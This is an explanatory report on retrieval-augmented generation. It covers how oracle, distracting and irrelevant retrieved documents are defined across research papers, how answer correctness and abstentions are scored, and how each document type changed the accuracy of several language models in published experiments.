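# Oracle, distracting and irrelevant retrieved documents: how the types are defined and how each affects answer correctness

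## What does a retriever hand to a language model?

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) answers questions in two steps. A search program picks documents from a collection, and a language model then writes an answer with those documents in its input. Lewis and colleagues introduced the term in 2020. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes RAG as the default way to give a model knowledge it did not get in training, such as a client's files or yesterday's news.

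The search often returns a mix of documents that contain the answer, documents on the right subject that lack it, and documents unrelated to the question. Researchers have measured how much each kind helps or harms the answer. Their results are hard to interpret without some idea of how the search ranks documents, what the model could have answered alone, and what the experimenters counted as correct.

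*The Power of Noise* (Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues, 2024) illustrates its experiments with a question from a set of real Google searches: "who owned the millennium falcon before han solo". The Millennium Falcon is the spaceship Han Solo captains in *Star Wars*, and the correct answer is Lando Calrissian, who lost it to Solo in a card game.

### From the question to the prompt

Before anyone asks a question, the system's builders split the collection into pieces short enough for several to fit in a prompt. Papers call these pieces documents, passages or chunks. Cuconasu and colleagues split the English Wikipedia of December 2018 into about 21 million passages of 100 words each. Splitting text at a fixed length is easy, but it can separate related facts, so that one passage describes a card game and the next names the man who lost it.

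The retriever scores passages against the question. The older kind of retriever does this by matching words. BM25, the standard formula, raises a passage's score for each word of the question that occurs in it. A rare word adds more than a common one, so "Falcon" adds a lot and "who" adds almost nothing. Each repetition of a word adds less than the last, and a long passage scores lower than a short one with the same matches. Tang and colleagues rate BM25 a strong baseline that needs little compute and is often the safer choice for names and identifiers. It handles paraphrase poorly. For example, a passage about "the freighter's previous captain" would share almost no words with the question.

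A dense retriever tries to compare meanings instead. A neural network called the encoder turns the question into a list of numbers, the vector q, and each passage into a vector d. The score is their dot product, s(q, d) = q · d, the sum of the products of matching entries. Texts on similar subjects tend to get vectors that point in similar directions, even when their wording differs. The system computes the passages' vectors once, in advance, so a search through millions of them is quick. But the encoder never processes the question and the passage together, which limits its precision.

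Many current systems run both searches and merge the rankings. *DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026), a benchmark of questions about the game Minecraft, uses reciprocal rank fusion, which gives a higher score to passages ranked near the top of either list.

Some systems add a reranker. *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough* (2026) describes a scheme in which the retriever picks J candidates, then a more expressive model reorders them and keeps the best K. The second model is often a cross-encoder, which processes the question and one candidate together. This is too slow for millions of passages but practical for a shortlist. In *The Distracting Effect*, Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025) reranked twenty candidates.

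A retriever gives the language model a short ranked list, the top k documents. Recall at k is the share of questions for which the needed document is among the first k. For the answerable questions of Thakur and colleagues, recall at 5 was 91.0%. That figure is inflated because they had already removed questions whose answer did not turn up in a similar search. Cuconasu and colleagues applied a looser test to ordinary questions, checking only whether the answer's wording occurred anywhere in the first k passages. BM25 passed for 30% of questions at k = 1 and 67% at k = 10; Contriever, a dense retriever, passed for 25% and 61%. So for a third of the questions or more, the top ten passages did not contain the answer's wording. A larger k would catch some of the missing answers, but it would also add more documents that lack them to the prompt.

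The system then pastes the k documents into a prompt. The template used by Cuconasu and colleagues first instructs the model to extract an answer of at most five tokens (words or pieces of words) from the documents, or to reply "NO-RES" if none of them contains the answer. The numbered documents follow, each with its title, and the question comes last. The template doesn't mark any document as better than another.

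The reader is the model that receives this prompt and writes the answer. Repantis, Gawde and colleagues (2026) take the name from older question-answering research in *Separating Semantic Competition from Context Length in RAG Reading*; other papers call the same component the generator. The reader can answer wrongly even when the search returns exactly the right passage. In one example from Cuconasu and colleagues, the prompt held only the passage containing the correct answer, Lando Calrissian, but the reader answered "Han Solo".

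In newer "agentic" systems, the model chooses whether to search, what to search for and when to stop. Each search still returns a list of candidates, which can be just as mixed.

### Why a similar document may not hold the answer

BM25 and dense retrievers both score a passage by its similarity to the question, which does not contain the answer. Naming the answer, Lando Calrissian, therefore does not raise a passage's BM25 score. It raises a dense retriever's score only as far as training has led the encoder to place answers near their questions.

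The passages in the Falcon example show the difficulty. In one of them, Han Solo "won the Millennium Falcon from Lando Calrissian" at cards. That sentence holds the answer but has neither "owned" nor "before" in it, and the reader must work out that the loser had been the owner. A second passage, from the same Wikipedia article, mentions the ship and adds that "ownership has changed several times", without giving the earlier owner's name. On wording alone it is arguably the better match. The third passage is about the novelist Richard Yates and the poor sales of his books. No sensible retriever would rank it highly for this question; Cuconasu and colleagues drew it at random. The passages stand for three types of document, whose exact borders differ from paper to paper:

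- An oracle document holds the answer or a fact needed to derive it, like the passage about the card game.
- A distracting document is close to the question in topic or wording but does not support the correct answer, like the passage about changes of ownership.
- An irrelevant document has no topical link to the question and no answer, like the passage about Yates.

In *Collapse of Dense Retrievers*, Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) found that dense retrievers favour short documents, matches near the start, repeated names and literal overlap with the question. When the researchers combined several of these features in a synthetic document without the answer, the retrievers ranked the document with the answer higher in fewer than 10% of cases. The test was a deliberate worst case, unlike ordinary collections, but a milder form of the problem occurs in every ranking. Amiraz and colleagues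 argue that wrong passages reach the top because they resemble the question, and that the same similarity can mislead the language model.

### What the reader can answer alone

Training text about *Star Wars* is plentiful, and many readers can name Lando Calrissian without any documents. If such a reader answers correctly with the card-game passage in its prompt, the passage may have contributed nothing. Tang and colleagues note more generally that a good score can come from the supplied evidence or from knowledge already in the model, and that the score alone is not enough to determine which.

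Closed-book accuracy, the share of questions the reader answers correctly with no documents, is the usual baseline for telling helpful documents from harmful ones. If a reader answers 60 of 100 questions correctly on its own and 85 with oracle documents, the documents have produced a net gain of 25 correct answers. If it answers only 50 correctly with distracting documents, it has lost at least 10 answers that it got right without them. Without the closed-book score, 50 out of 100 might look like a modest success.

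*How Retrieved Context Shapes Internal Representations in RAG* (Yeh and Li, 2026) applies the test to each question, labelling it easy for a model that answers it correctly closed-book and hard for one that doesn't. Out of 200 questions from each set, Google's Gemma3-27B answered 150 from TriviaQA (quiz questions), 117 from Natural Questions (Google searches) and 66 from PopQA (facts about obscure people and things). Alibaba's Qwen3-Next-80B did about as well on the first two sets but answered 152 from PopQA. That last figure warrants some caution because the same Qwen model also graded the answers.

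Language models now answer far more questions correctly without retrieved documents. The four small readers that Cuconasu and colleagues tested in 2024 had closed-book accuracies between 5% and 12% on Natural Questions, against roughly 60% for the three readers of Yeh and Li, although part of the gap comes from stricter scoring in the older work. By September 2025, Haas, Yona and colleagues considered both TriviaQA and Natural Questions saturated, meaning too easy to separate the strongest models (*SimpleQA Verified*). When a reader already knows most of the answers, an oracle document can raise its accuracy only a little, but a bad document can lower it a lot.

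### When an answer counts as correct

Experimenters use four main measures of answer correctness. Exact match requires the reply to equal an accepted answer, ignoring capitalization, punctuation and articles. Answer inclusion requires only that an accepted answer appear in the reply. Token F1 gives partial credit for shared words. It equals 2PR / (P + R), where P is the share of the reply's words that are in the accepted answer and R is the share of the accepted answer's words that are in the reply. The fourth measure is the verdict of a second language model, called the judge, which receives the question, the accepted answer and the reply.

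Suppose the only accepted answer is "Lando Calrissian" and the reader replies "Han Solo won it from Lando Calrissian". Exact match gives 0 and answer inclusion gives 1. Two of the reply's seven words match, so P = 2/7, R = 1 and F1 = 4/9, or 0.44. Other replies split the measures in other ways:

| Reply | Exact match | Answer inclusion | Token F1 | Verdict of a sound judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
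| Lando Calrissian | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | correct |
| Han Solo won it from Lando Calrissian | 0 | 1 | 0.44 | correct |
| Lando | 0 | 0 | 0.67 | correct |
| Han Solo, not Lando Calrissian | 0 | 1 | 0.57 | incorrect |
| NO-RES | 0 | 0 | 0.00 | abstention |

The fourth reply rejects the right answer, but answer inclusion still counts it as correct, and token F1 scores it higher than the true sentence in the second row.

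Such disagreements are large in practice. Repantis and colleagues scored one set of outputs from the small model Phi-2 at 24.5% by exact match, 70.0% by answer inclusion and 0.459 by token F1. In *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models* (2023), Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues had people check the closed-book answers of InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, to 301 questions. This closed-book baseline scored 12.6% by exact match and 71.4% by human judgment. With a few worked examples in its prompt, InstructGPT ranked below all ten retrieval-based systems by exact match and above them all by human judgment. *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation* (2023) reports a similar divergence. Exact match is therefore a poor way to compare a terse reader with a wordy one. It is safer for comparing two prompts given to the same reader, provided the documents do not also change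 the length of its replies.

In 2023, InstructGPT as a judge scored its own answers at 77.1%, above the human figure, and accepted 30 long replies with invented content, of which GPT-4 accepted only 9. Model judges have since improved. In *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026), GPT-5.6-Sol agreed with human annotators on 90% to 93% of answers, and Yeh and Li found one disagreement in 50. Haas and colleagues report that judges still struggle with cases such as nearly correct numbers and hedged replies. An error rate of several percent matters when two document types differ by only a few points, though errors that affect both types equally partly cancel.

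### How abstentions count

An abstention is a reply that says the documents do not contain the answer. Exact match, answer inclusion and token F1 all give the abstention "NO-RES" a zero, the same as the wrong answer "Han Solo", although a user can respond sensibly to an abstention and may believe a wrong answer. Many recent judges therefore label each reply correct, incorrect or not attempted. Incorrect answers and abstentions can be hard to tell apart. In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026), a human annotator agreed with the judge, GPT-4o-mini, on 84% of abstention verdicts. In most of the disputed cases, the judge labelled the reply an abstention and the annotator did not.

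Experimenters must still combine the three verdicts into one score. The simplest score is the share of all questions answered correctly. Haas and colleagues instead take the harmonic mean of that share and the share of attempted questions answered correctly. (They also call this F1, but it doesn't measure shared words.) A reader that gives 60 correct answers and 20 wrong ones, and abstains on 20 questions, has a simple score of 60%. It answered 75% of the attempted questions correctly, so its harmonic mean is 66.7%. If it guessed on the 20 questions it had skipped and got them all wrong, the simple score would stay at 60% and the harmonic mean would fall to 60%.

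Whether an abstention is a mistake depends on the documents. "NO-RES" is a failure when the prompt contains the card-game passage, but it is the response Cuconasu and colleagues instruct the model to give when the prompt contains only the Yates passage. Even then, a model that ignores the instruction and answers correctly from memory gets the point. Thakur and colleagues score answerable and unanswerable questions separately. On answerable questions, they give 1 for a correct answer, 0.5 for a partly correct one and 0 for an error or an abstention. On unanswerable questions, they report a Correct Abstention Rate, the share on which the model responds that it lacks the answer. A flat denial, such as a reply that the Falcon had no owner before Solo, does not count.

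Abstentions also distort the closed-book baseline. On its *SimpleQA Verified* page, the research group Epoch AI reports how models answer a thousand factual questions without documents. When given only the question, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to answer 82% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.5 64% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 2%. Since August 2026, Epoch AI has added an instruction that begins "This is a guessing game, not a test", and the average rate of declining among the models it retested fell from 15% to under 1%. Without such an instruction, a closed-book score can understate how many questions a cautious model can answer correctly, and so overstate the gain from adding documents.

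## What makes a document oracle, distracting or irrelevant?

Researchers use the same terms for different kinds of documents. "Distracting" may describe a high-ranking passage without the answer, a passage with a deliberately planted error, or a document picked at random. An accuracy figure for "distracting" documents is hard to interpret without knowing how the experimenters chose the documents.

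### Documents found by searching or sampling

Cuconasu and colleagues sort passages into four types. The gold document is the Wikipedia passage that comes with the question in the Natural Questions data and contains the answer. Relevant documents are all passages that contain the correct answer and are useful for the question, including the gold document. A distracting document resembles the question in meaning but lacks the answer. Their example is a question about the colour of Napoléon's horse and a passage that gives the colour of his first wife's horse. They use the retriever's highest-scoring non-relevant passages as distracting documents. Random documents come from anywhere in the collection.

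Ren, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the Factual Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models with Retrieval Augmentation*, use rank to grade the passages that lack the answer. For each question, they work down a dense retriever's top 100 results, collecting ten "golden" passages that contain a correct answer and ten "high-related incorrect" passages that don't. They draw "weak-related incorrect" passages at random from those left in the 100 that lack the answer, and "random incorrect" passages from the whole of Wikipedia. Rank is a rough measure of relatedness because it depends on the size of the collection. The passage ranked 90th among millions may still be on topic, while the file ranked 90th in a company archive of 200 probably has nothing to do with the question.

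Yeh and Li describe the retriever's output as a mixture. Each retrieved document dᵢ is a draw from one of three distributions:

dᵢ ~ α₁P_rel + α₂P_dist + α₃P_rand, where α₁ + α₂ + α₃ = 1

The weights α are the chances that a retrieved document is relevant, distracting or random. If they are 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1, a search for 20 documents returns on average 4 relevant, 14 distracting and 2 random ones. A better retriever has a larger α₁, the weight for relevant documents. The formula ignores rank, although in real search results the first document is more likely to be relevant than the twentieth.

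In this scheme, a relevant document contains the answer or partial information that directly supports it. A distracting document is semantically very similar to the question but contains nothing that helps derive the answer. A random document is neither similar nor helpful. One of Yeh and Li's questions is who set fire to his guitar at the Monterey Pop festival in 1967. The relevant passage names Jimi Hendrix. The distracting passage mentions Monterey Pop, 1967 and a call for the audience to "smash it up, burn it up", but not Hendrix. The random passage is about film casting. For their experiments, Yeh and Li took the random documents from the search results for a different question in the same dataset.

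In *VisDoM*, Suri, Mathur and colleagues (2024) use "distracting" to describe whole files. The questions in their benchmark are about tables, charts and slides in collections of PDFs, with about eight files and 129 pages per question on average. They pick the distracting files at random from the same dataset, regardless of similarity to the question. One dataset has questions about graphs in scientific papers, on subjects from software testing to phase diagrams, so a question about software testing could come with a physics paper as its "distracting" document. Most other researchers would call that paper random or irrelevant.

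*Worse than Zero-shot?* (Zeng, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) labels documents by their effect on a verdict. Its benchmark, RAGuard, has 2,648 claims by US presidential candidates, which a model must judge true or false, and 16,331 Reddit posts found through Google. A supporting post helps the model reach the correct verdict. A misleading post steers it towards the wrong one through selective framing, omission or bias, and may be partly true. An irrelevant post lacks information specific enough to settle the claim. About 16% of the posts are supporting, 11% misleading and 73% irrelevant. Five models, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, judged 61% to 75% of claims correctly without documents. Given only a misleading post, they judged 28% to 46% correctly, which is below the 50% expected from random guessing.

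### Documents written for the experiment

Other researchers write or alter documents to get the type they want. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Magic Mushroom*, start from a golden document, which supports the correct answer, and define four types of noise:

- Distracting noise is a golden document in which the researchers have replaced the facts needed for the answer with false ones.
- Low-quality noise is an on-topic passage with other facts falsified, little information or broken formatting.
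- Inconsequential noise is accurate text from near the golden passage on the same Wikipedia page. GPT-4 checks that it doesn't disclose the answer.
- Irrelevant noise comes from Wikipedia pages that belong to a different question.

Each reader model received ten documents, in varying mixes of golden and noisy. With ten golden documents, the small model Llama-3.1-8B scored 84.1 out of 100 for correctness, as graded by GPT-4. It scored 73.9 with five golden documents and five noisy ones of mixed types, and 18.0 with ten noisy ones. It had scored 36.8 without any documents, so the ten noisy documents made it fail on questions it could answer without them. When each type of noise was added separately, distracting noise was the most harmful and irrelevant noise the least.

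Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Intrusion Pathway*, divide context into five classes, which they describe as the field's standard. They illustrate them with the unfinished sentence "The capital of Germany is":

- Golden context contains the answer: "Germany's capital city is Berlin."
- Counterfactual context asserts a competing answer: "The capital of Germany is Munich."
- Related context states the same kind of fact about something else: "The capital of France is Paris."
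- Irrelevant context is a coherent statement from another domain: "Computers are useful."
- Random context is a word or short string with no meaningful content: "Calculator."

The table places each researcher's terms under the three types as this report defines them. Some fit only loosely.

| Source | Oracle | Distracting | Irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cuconasu and colleagues | "gold": the annotated passage; "relevant": any useful passage with the answer | "distracting": top-ranked, without the answer | "random": from anywhere in the collection |
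| Ren and colleagues | "golden": retrieved, with a correct answer | "high-related incorrect" and "weak-related incorrect": in the top 100, without the answer | "random incorrect": from the whole collection, without the answer |
| Yeh and Li | "relevant": the answer or partial support for it | "distracting": similar to the question, no support | "random": low similarity, no support |
| Suri and colleagues | "oracle": the file the question is about | "distracting": random file from the same dataset | no separate type |
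| Zeng and colleagues | "supporting": helps towards the correct verdict | "misleading": pushes towards the wrong verdict; "irrelevant": on topic but not decisive | "random": defined, but not used as a label |
| Zhang and colleagues | "golden": supports the correct answer | "distracting": false key facts; "low quality"; "inconsequential": accurate, without the answer | "irrelevant": from another question's pages |
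| Kukreja and colleagues | "golden": contains the answer | "counterfactual": asserts a wrong answer; "related": same kind of fact, different subject | "irrelevant": from another domain; "random": no meaningful content |

### One passage, any passage or all the passages needed?

"Oracle" and "gold" sometimes mean only the passage that an annotator marked. Cuconasu and colleagues note that other passages in their collection may contain the answer, but they do not count these as gold. Ren and colleagues accept any retrieved passage that contains a correct answer. The choice of definition affects a retriever's score. If a retriever misses the annotated passage about the card game but finds another article that says Lando Calrissian once owned the Falcon, the reader still gets the answer, but the retrieval counts as a failure when only the annotated passage is accepted.

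Questions with several steps create a different problem because they may need facts from more than one document. Levy, Shlomov and Choshen (2026) give an example in *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality*: "Where does Ulysses Kay's birth city hold NASCAR races?" One document may say where Kay was born and another where that city holds its races. A definition based only on whether a document contains the answer would class the birthplace document as distracting, although the fact in it is needed to answer the question. Yeh and Li avoid this by counting a document as relevant if it supplies a necessary intermediate fact. Under their definition, however, a prompt can contain an oracle document and still not contain enough to answer the question.

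In *Lost but Not Only in the Middle*, Hutter, Rau and colleagues measured how the position of the oracle document changes a reader's accuracy. Their baseline without distractors supplies one or two oracle documents per question, but each prompt in the position tests has exactly one, even for HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from two Wikipedia passages. If the other passage is missing, the reader has to supply its fact from memory. Some errors may therefore come from incomplete evidence, regardless of the document's position. For questions with several steps, experimenters should report whether the prompt held every document needed or only one of them.

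Zeng and colleagues use "oracle" in yet another way. In their "Oracle Retrieval" test, the model receives a post linked to the claim, whether the post is supporting, misleading or irrelevant. Accuracy was 51% to 61%, and every model did worse than it did without documents. Most of the posts in the collection contained no decisive evidence, so this result doesn't show that the right evidence makes models worse at fact-checking, as the usual sense of "oracle" would suggest.

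### Must a distracting document state a wrong answer?

Cuconasu et al., Ren et al., and Yeh and Li require only that a distracting document be close to the question and lack the answer. Zhang et al. require it to contain false statements where the answer should be, and they class an accurate passage on the right subject as inconsequential.

Many documents fall between these two definitions. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024) built some of them for *How Easily do Irrelevant Inputs Skew the Responses of Large Language Models?* One question is which city the basketball player Julius Erving was born in, and the accepted answer is New York City. GPT-4 Turbo wrote a passage about a memorable game Erving played in Baltimore. The passage doesn't say he was born there, but it mentions a city alongside his name, so a careless reader may answer "Baltimore". The passage about the horse of Napoléon's wife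 could mislead in the same way because it mentions a colour. By contrast, the Falcon passage about changes of ownership names no earlier owner, so a reader would have to get a name from elsewhere.

A document can mislead even if it is accurate. RAGuard links a true claim about insulin for Medicare beneficiaries to a Reddit post whose title begins "My dad is spending $700/mo on insulin", and labels the post "misleading". The father's bill may be accurate, but one family's costs don't refute a claim about a national programme.

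The types differ enough in content that their effects should not be averaged together. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, every type except distracting noise caused severe losses only once about 90% of the documents were noise. *A Single Pass Captures the Gain of Document Assessment in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) also compares two kinds of distractor, in tests where a model assesses documents before selecting which to use. Passages taken from other questions were easy to separate from the evidence, but generated passages that asserted a plausible wrong answer were harder. A document on a related subject may do no harm. Kukreja and colleagues found that the sentence about Paris raised a model's score for "Berlin".

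Yeh and Li group these cases under one label. Their instructions tell a language model to label a document "distracting" if it contradicts the correct answer, contains plausible but misleading facts, or merely discusses things related to the question. Their results for distracting documents are averages over all three kinds, in whatever proportions the retriever returned them. These averages are realistic for a system that uses the same retriever and collection, but they are less helpful for predicting what would happen in an archive full of outdated price lists, where many of the wrong documents state a definite wrong answer.

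The broad definition is more useful for studying retrievers, which return many passages that assert nothing false. This report uses it, with a note wherever an experiment used documents that state a wrong answer. Amiraz and colleagues replace the yes-or-no label with a score for how strongly each passage distracts a given reader.

### Does "irrelevant" include distracting documents?

Much of the literature uses "irrelevant" even for text that is related to the question. Wu et al. divide irrelevant text into three grades: unrelated, partially related and related to the question. The passage about Erving's game in Baltimore belongs to the related grade. Wu and colleagues call a passage relevant if it leads to a definite answer, right or wrong, so a passage that said Erving was born in Baltimore would be relevant.

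Even their "unrelated" passages are chosen for similarity to the question. For the Erving question, they searched passages about other people's places of birth and took the closest match, which describes the Baltimore homes of a man named Bonaparte. It has no connection to Erving but mentions a city where somebody lived. A random passage about poor book sales would be a much easier test.

Zeng and colleagues also use "irrelevant" for documents on the right topic, and call unrelated ones "random". They reclassify the documents that Cuconasu and colleagues call distracting as irrelevant. Hutter and colleagues use "distractor" as the general term, and distinguish hard distractors, found by BM25, from random ones.

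Cuconasu and colleagues would call the passage about the Falcon's changes of ownership distracting, Zhang and colleagues would call it inconsequential, and Zeng and colleagues would call it irrelevant. It has no obvious place among the five classes of Kukreja and colleagues, because their related context is about a different subject and their irrelevant context shares no subject with the question. This is a serious gap in a scheme meant to cover any context, since retrievers often return such passages.

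The meaning of "random" also varies between papers. Cuconasu and colleagues use it for an ordinary passage about something else, which Kukreja and colleagues would call irrelevant. Kukreja and colleagues use it for a word like "Calculator". Two papers can therefore report opposite effects of "irrelevant" or "random" documents without contradicting each other, so readers have to look at the documents to compare the results.

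### How a document gets its label

The easiest way to label documents is by retrieval rank, but the top-ranked passage may be either the best evidence or the most convincing distractor. Experimenters therefore also test whether the document supports the answer.

The most common test is an answer-string filter, a program that searches each passage for an accepted answer. Hutter and colleagues retrieved up to 1,000 passages per question with BM25 and removed those that contained the answer. The rest could serve as hard distractors. This is fast and repeatable, but the presence of a name is not the same as support for an answer. Suppose that "Lando Calrissian" is the only accepted answer to the Falcon question. The passages below are invented to show what the filter does:

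| Passage | Correct type | Filter's label |
|---|---|---|
| Han Solo won the Falcon from Lando Calrissian. | oracle | oracle |
| Billy Dee Williams plays Lando Calrissian. | distracting | oracle |
| Lando Calrissian never owned the Falcon. | distracting | oracle |
| Calrissian lost the Falcon to Solo at cards. | oracle | distracting |

The mistake in the last row is the most damaging because it puts a document with the answer into a set that is supposed to lack it. A longer list of accepted answers, with "Lando" and "Calrissian" as separate entries, would catch this case but also match more passages that only mention the man. The filter is useless for yes-or-no questions, since almost any passage may contain the word "no".

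An entailment model tests meaning instead of wording. It estimates whether a passage supports a statement, such as "Lando Calrissian owned the Millennium Falcon before Han Solo", contradicts it or does neither. Zhang and colleagues cite work by Yoran and colleagues, who used such a model to remove passages that didn't support an answer. An entailment model can reject the passage about Billy Dee Williams, which the string filter wrongly accepts. It may also reject the card-game passage, which only implies that Calrissian had owned the ship. If a question takes several steps to answer, there may be no single passage that entails the answer, so the test can discard every document the reader needs.

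A language-model annotator can follow more detailed instructions. Yeh and Li gave GPT-5 the question, the accepted answers and one document. It had to label the document relevant, distracting or neutral, state its confidence, give a short reason, copy out the supporting words and say whether the support was direct, indirect or one step of several. It could use general knowledge to recognise an implied answer. This helps with the card game example, but an annotator that knows the films may also mark a passage as relevant if it describes Solo winning the ship from an old friend without naming him. A reader that doesn't know the films still can't name the friend.

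Zeng and colleagues instead gave GPT-4 a claim and one post and asked for a verdict. They labelled the post "supporting" if the verdict was correct, "misleading" if it was wrong, and "irrelevant" if the post didn't contribute. The labels therefore record how each post affected one model. GPT-4 may reach a correct verdict from its own knowledge, so a weak post can be labelled "supporting". The misleading posts were selected because GPT-4 got the claim wrong when given them. Other models often make similar mistakes, so part of the drop to 28% to 46% comes from this selection. The figure shows how badly such posts can mislead a reader, but not how often a typical misleading post would do so.

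People can correct some of these errors, but only in samples. Yeh and Li checked 50 of GPT-5's document labels by hand. They agreed with all the relevant labels and found that fewer than 5% of the distracting documents gave indirect help towards the answer. That rate is low for a single document, but a prompt with more distracting documents is more likely to contain a hint. If each distracting document had a 5% chance of containing one, independently of the others, 14% of prompts with three distracting documents would contain at least one hint, as would 40% of prompts with ten.

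### When a "distractor" holds the answer

Vague questions make this mistake likely. Suri and colleagues originally collected questions such as "What baselines did they consider?", which makes sense to someone reading a particular paper but may have good answers in several of ten papers. The researchers had GPT-4o write more specific versions, and a human reviewer chose among them. The reviewer also searched the collection for other documents that might answer each question and discarded questions that remained ambiguous.

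They then removed the oracle file and let GPT-4o decline to answer. Its refusal rate rose from between 4% and 40%, depending on the dataset, to between 94% and 98%. If many of the distracting files had held the answer, the model should have kept answering. This is a sensible check on a whole benchmark and easy to run, but it can miss answers that the model fails to find. GPT-4o probably missed some, at least on the dataset where it refused 40% of the time with the oracle file present. The few questions it still answered do not prove that a file was mislabeled, since it may have guessed or already known the answer.

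Wrong labels of this kind make distracting documents look less harmful than they are. Suppose a reader answers 80% of questions correctly with an oracle document and 40% with a true distractor. If one in ten documents labeled as distractors holds the answer, the measured accuracy is 0.9 × 40 + 0.1 × 80 = 44%, so distractors appear to lower accuracy by 36 points instead of 40. Another team with a stricter filter would measure the full 40-point drop and might attribute the difference to the reader. The wrong labels also lower the retriever's score, because finding a useful document that nobody had listed counts as an error.

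In October 2026, Levy and colleagues published an audit of such labels. They had added documents from five public benchmarks to a collection and, without checking the text, treated a document as a distractor if its identifier was not on the list of relevant documents for the test questions. For the audit, they paired 100 distractors with questions and asked a language model, Claude, to judge each pair. Claude rated 91 not relevant, 9 partially relevant and none fully relevant.

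Half of the distractors were paired with the question BM25 matched to them most closely, and half with a random question. Of the 50 close matches, 8 were partially relevant, compared with 1 of the 50 random pairs. All nine came from the two biomedical benchmarks, where many documents share the same terms. The labels are therefore less reliable for documents that resemble the question, and these are the documents a retriever is most likely to return.

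The audit is reassuring about the collection as a whole, but it is small. Levy and colleagues report that 0% of distractors were fully relevant, with a confidence interval of 0% to 0%. They got that interval by resampling their data, which cannot produce a case that isn't in the sample. When a sample of n contains no errors, a common rule puts the upper limit of the error rate at about 3/n, which is 3% for all 100 pairs and 6% for the 50 close matches. No person checked Claude's judgments, so a distractor containing an answer that Claude overlooked would count as correctly labeled.

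The close matches were also easier than they sound. Each was found by taking a distractor and looking for the question that suited it best, whereas a retriever searches the entire collection for the document that best suits a given question. Most distractors never rank near the top for any question, so a random sample of them contains few of the documents that a reader would receive. An audit of hard distractors would have to sample from the top of the rankings, where unlisted answers are most likely to appear.

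## What does each type do when it is the only document?

Yeh and Li compared the three types by putting a single document in the prompt. They used 200 questions each from TriviaQA, Natural Questions, PopQA and StrategyQA. StrategyQA's yes-or-no questions, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop, take several unstated steps to answer. The relevant and distracting documents came from the top twenty 256-word passages in a search of about 1.4 trillion tokens of text. They tested three models from 2025: Gemma3-27B, Qwen3-Next-80B and Meta's Llama4-17B.

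For Gemma and Llama, they also tested the base model, which was trained only to continue text. The instruction-tuned model, which most people use, was further trained to follow requests. The table gives Gemma's results on TriviaQA as percentages of replies. Easy questions are the 150 that Gemma answered correctly without any documents, and hard questions are the other 50.

| Gemma3-27B | Document | Easy: correct | Easy: wrong | Easy: abstained | Hard: correct | Hard: wrong | Hard: abstained |
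|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | relevant | 92.4 | 4.2 | 3.4 | 52.5 | 35.6 | 11.9 |
| Base | distracting | 79.5 | 15.8 | 4.7 | 14.8 | 72.4 | 12.8 |
| Base | random | 89.4 | 6.8 | 3.8 | 15.6 | 65.4 | 19.0 |
| Tuned | relevant | 90.4 | 6.5 | 3.1 | 65.2 | 27.8 | 7.0 |
| Tuned | distracting | 8.5 | 29.7 | 61.8 | 0.7 | 25.1 | 74.2 |
| Tuned | random | 1.7 | 0.7 | 97.6 | 0.0 | 1.9 | 98.1 |

A single useless passage made the tuned model fail on almost all the questions it could answer without any passage. It nearly always abstained when the passage was random, but when the passage was distracting, it abstained on 61.8% of easy questions and answered another 29.7% wrongly.

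The distracting passage produced about forty times as many wrong answers as the random passage, even though the model answered more easy questions correctly with the distracting passage (8.5%) than with the random one (1.7%). When the tuned model attempted an easy question with a distracting passage, it was wrong 78% of the time.

With only 50 questions, differences of a few points on the hard questions mean little. The percentages must be based on several prompts per question, with different passages, because 0.7% of 50 questions is less than one question.

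### What the easy and hard questions show

Without the split into easy and hard questions, a relevant passage would seem to help only modestly. Gemma answered 75% of the 200 questions correctly closed-book, and about 84% with a relevant passage when the two groups are weighted by size. Hard questions added 16 points to the overall score, and easy ones subtracted 7, for a net gain of 9.

The split between easy and hard questions also shows that the tuned model's abstentions had little to do with what it could answer from memory. With a random passage, it abstained on 97.6% of easy questions and 98.1% of hard ones. The base model answered 89.4% of easy questions correctly with the same kind of passage, so the tuned model evidently abstains even when an irrelevant passage doesn't prevent a correct answer.

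That caution helps on hard questions. With a random passage, the base model answered 65.4% of them wrongly and the tuned model 1.9%. With a distracting passage, tuning cut wrong answers on hard questions from 72.4% to 25.1%, but raised wrong answers on easy questions from 15.8% to 29.7%.

On easy questions, where the base model seldom abstained, it gave 15.8% wrong answers with a distracting passage and 6.8% with a random one. The distracting passage therefore misled it more often even when abstention had almost no effect.

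### Other readers and question sets

The next table gives the tuned models' results on easy questions. Each cell lists the percentages correct, wrong and abstained, in that order.

| Question set | Gemma, distracting | Gemma, random | Llama, distracting | Llama, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 8.5 / 29.7 / 61.8 | 1.7 / 0.7 / 97.6 | 34.6 / 26.4 / 39.0 | 38.7 / 2.5 / 58.8 |
| Natural Questions | 8.0 / 39.0 / 53.0 | 2.2 / 0.3 / 97.5 | 33.5 / 34.5 / 32.0 | 34.5 / 5.3 / 60.2 |
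| PopQA | 3.6 / 52.7 / 43.7 | 0.2 / 5.1 / 94.7 | 2.5 / 26.1 / 71.4 | 0.4 / 0.8 / 98.8 |
| StrategyQA | 22.7 / 19.7 / 57.6 | 1.2 / 0.5 / 98.3 | 38.5 / 24.8 / 36.7 | 13.8 / 6.1 / 80.1 |

For both readers and on all four sets, distracting passages produced more wrong answers and random passages produced more abstentions. The drop in correct answers varied much more between readers. With a random passage, Llama still answered over a third of easy TriviaQA questions correctly, while Gemma answered almost none. Yeh and Li report only the share of correct answers for Qwen, which on easy TriviaQA questions was 48.8% with a distracting passage and 33.9% with a random one. Gemma's 8.5% is therefore extreme and doesn't represent how distracting documents affect readers in general.

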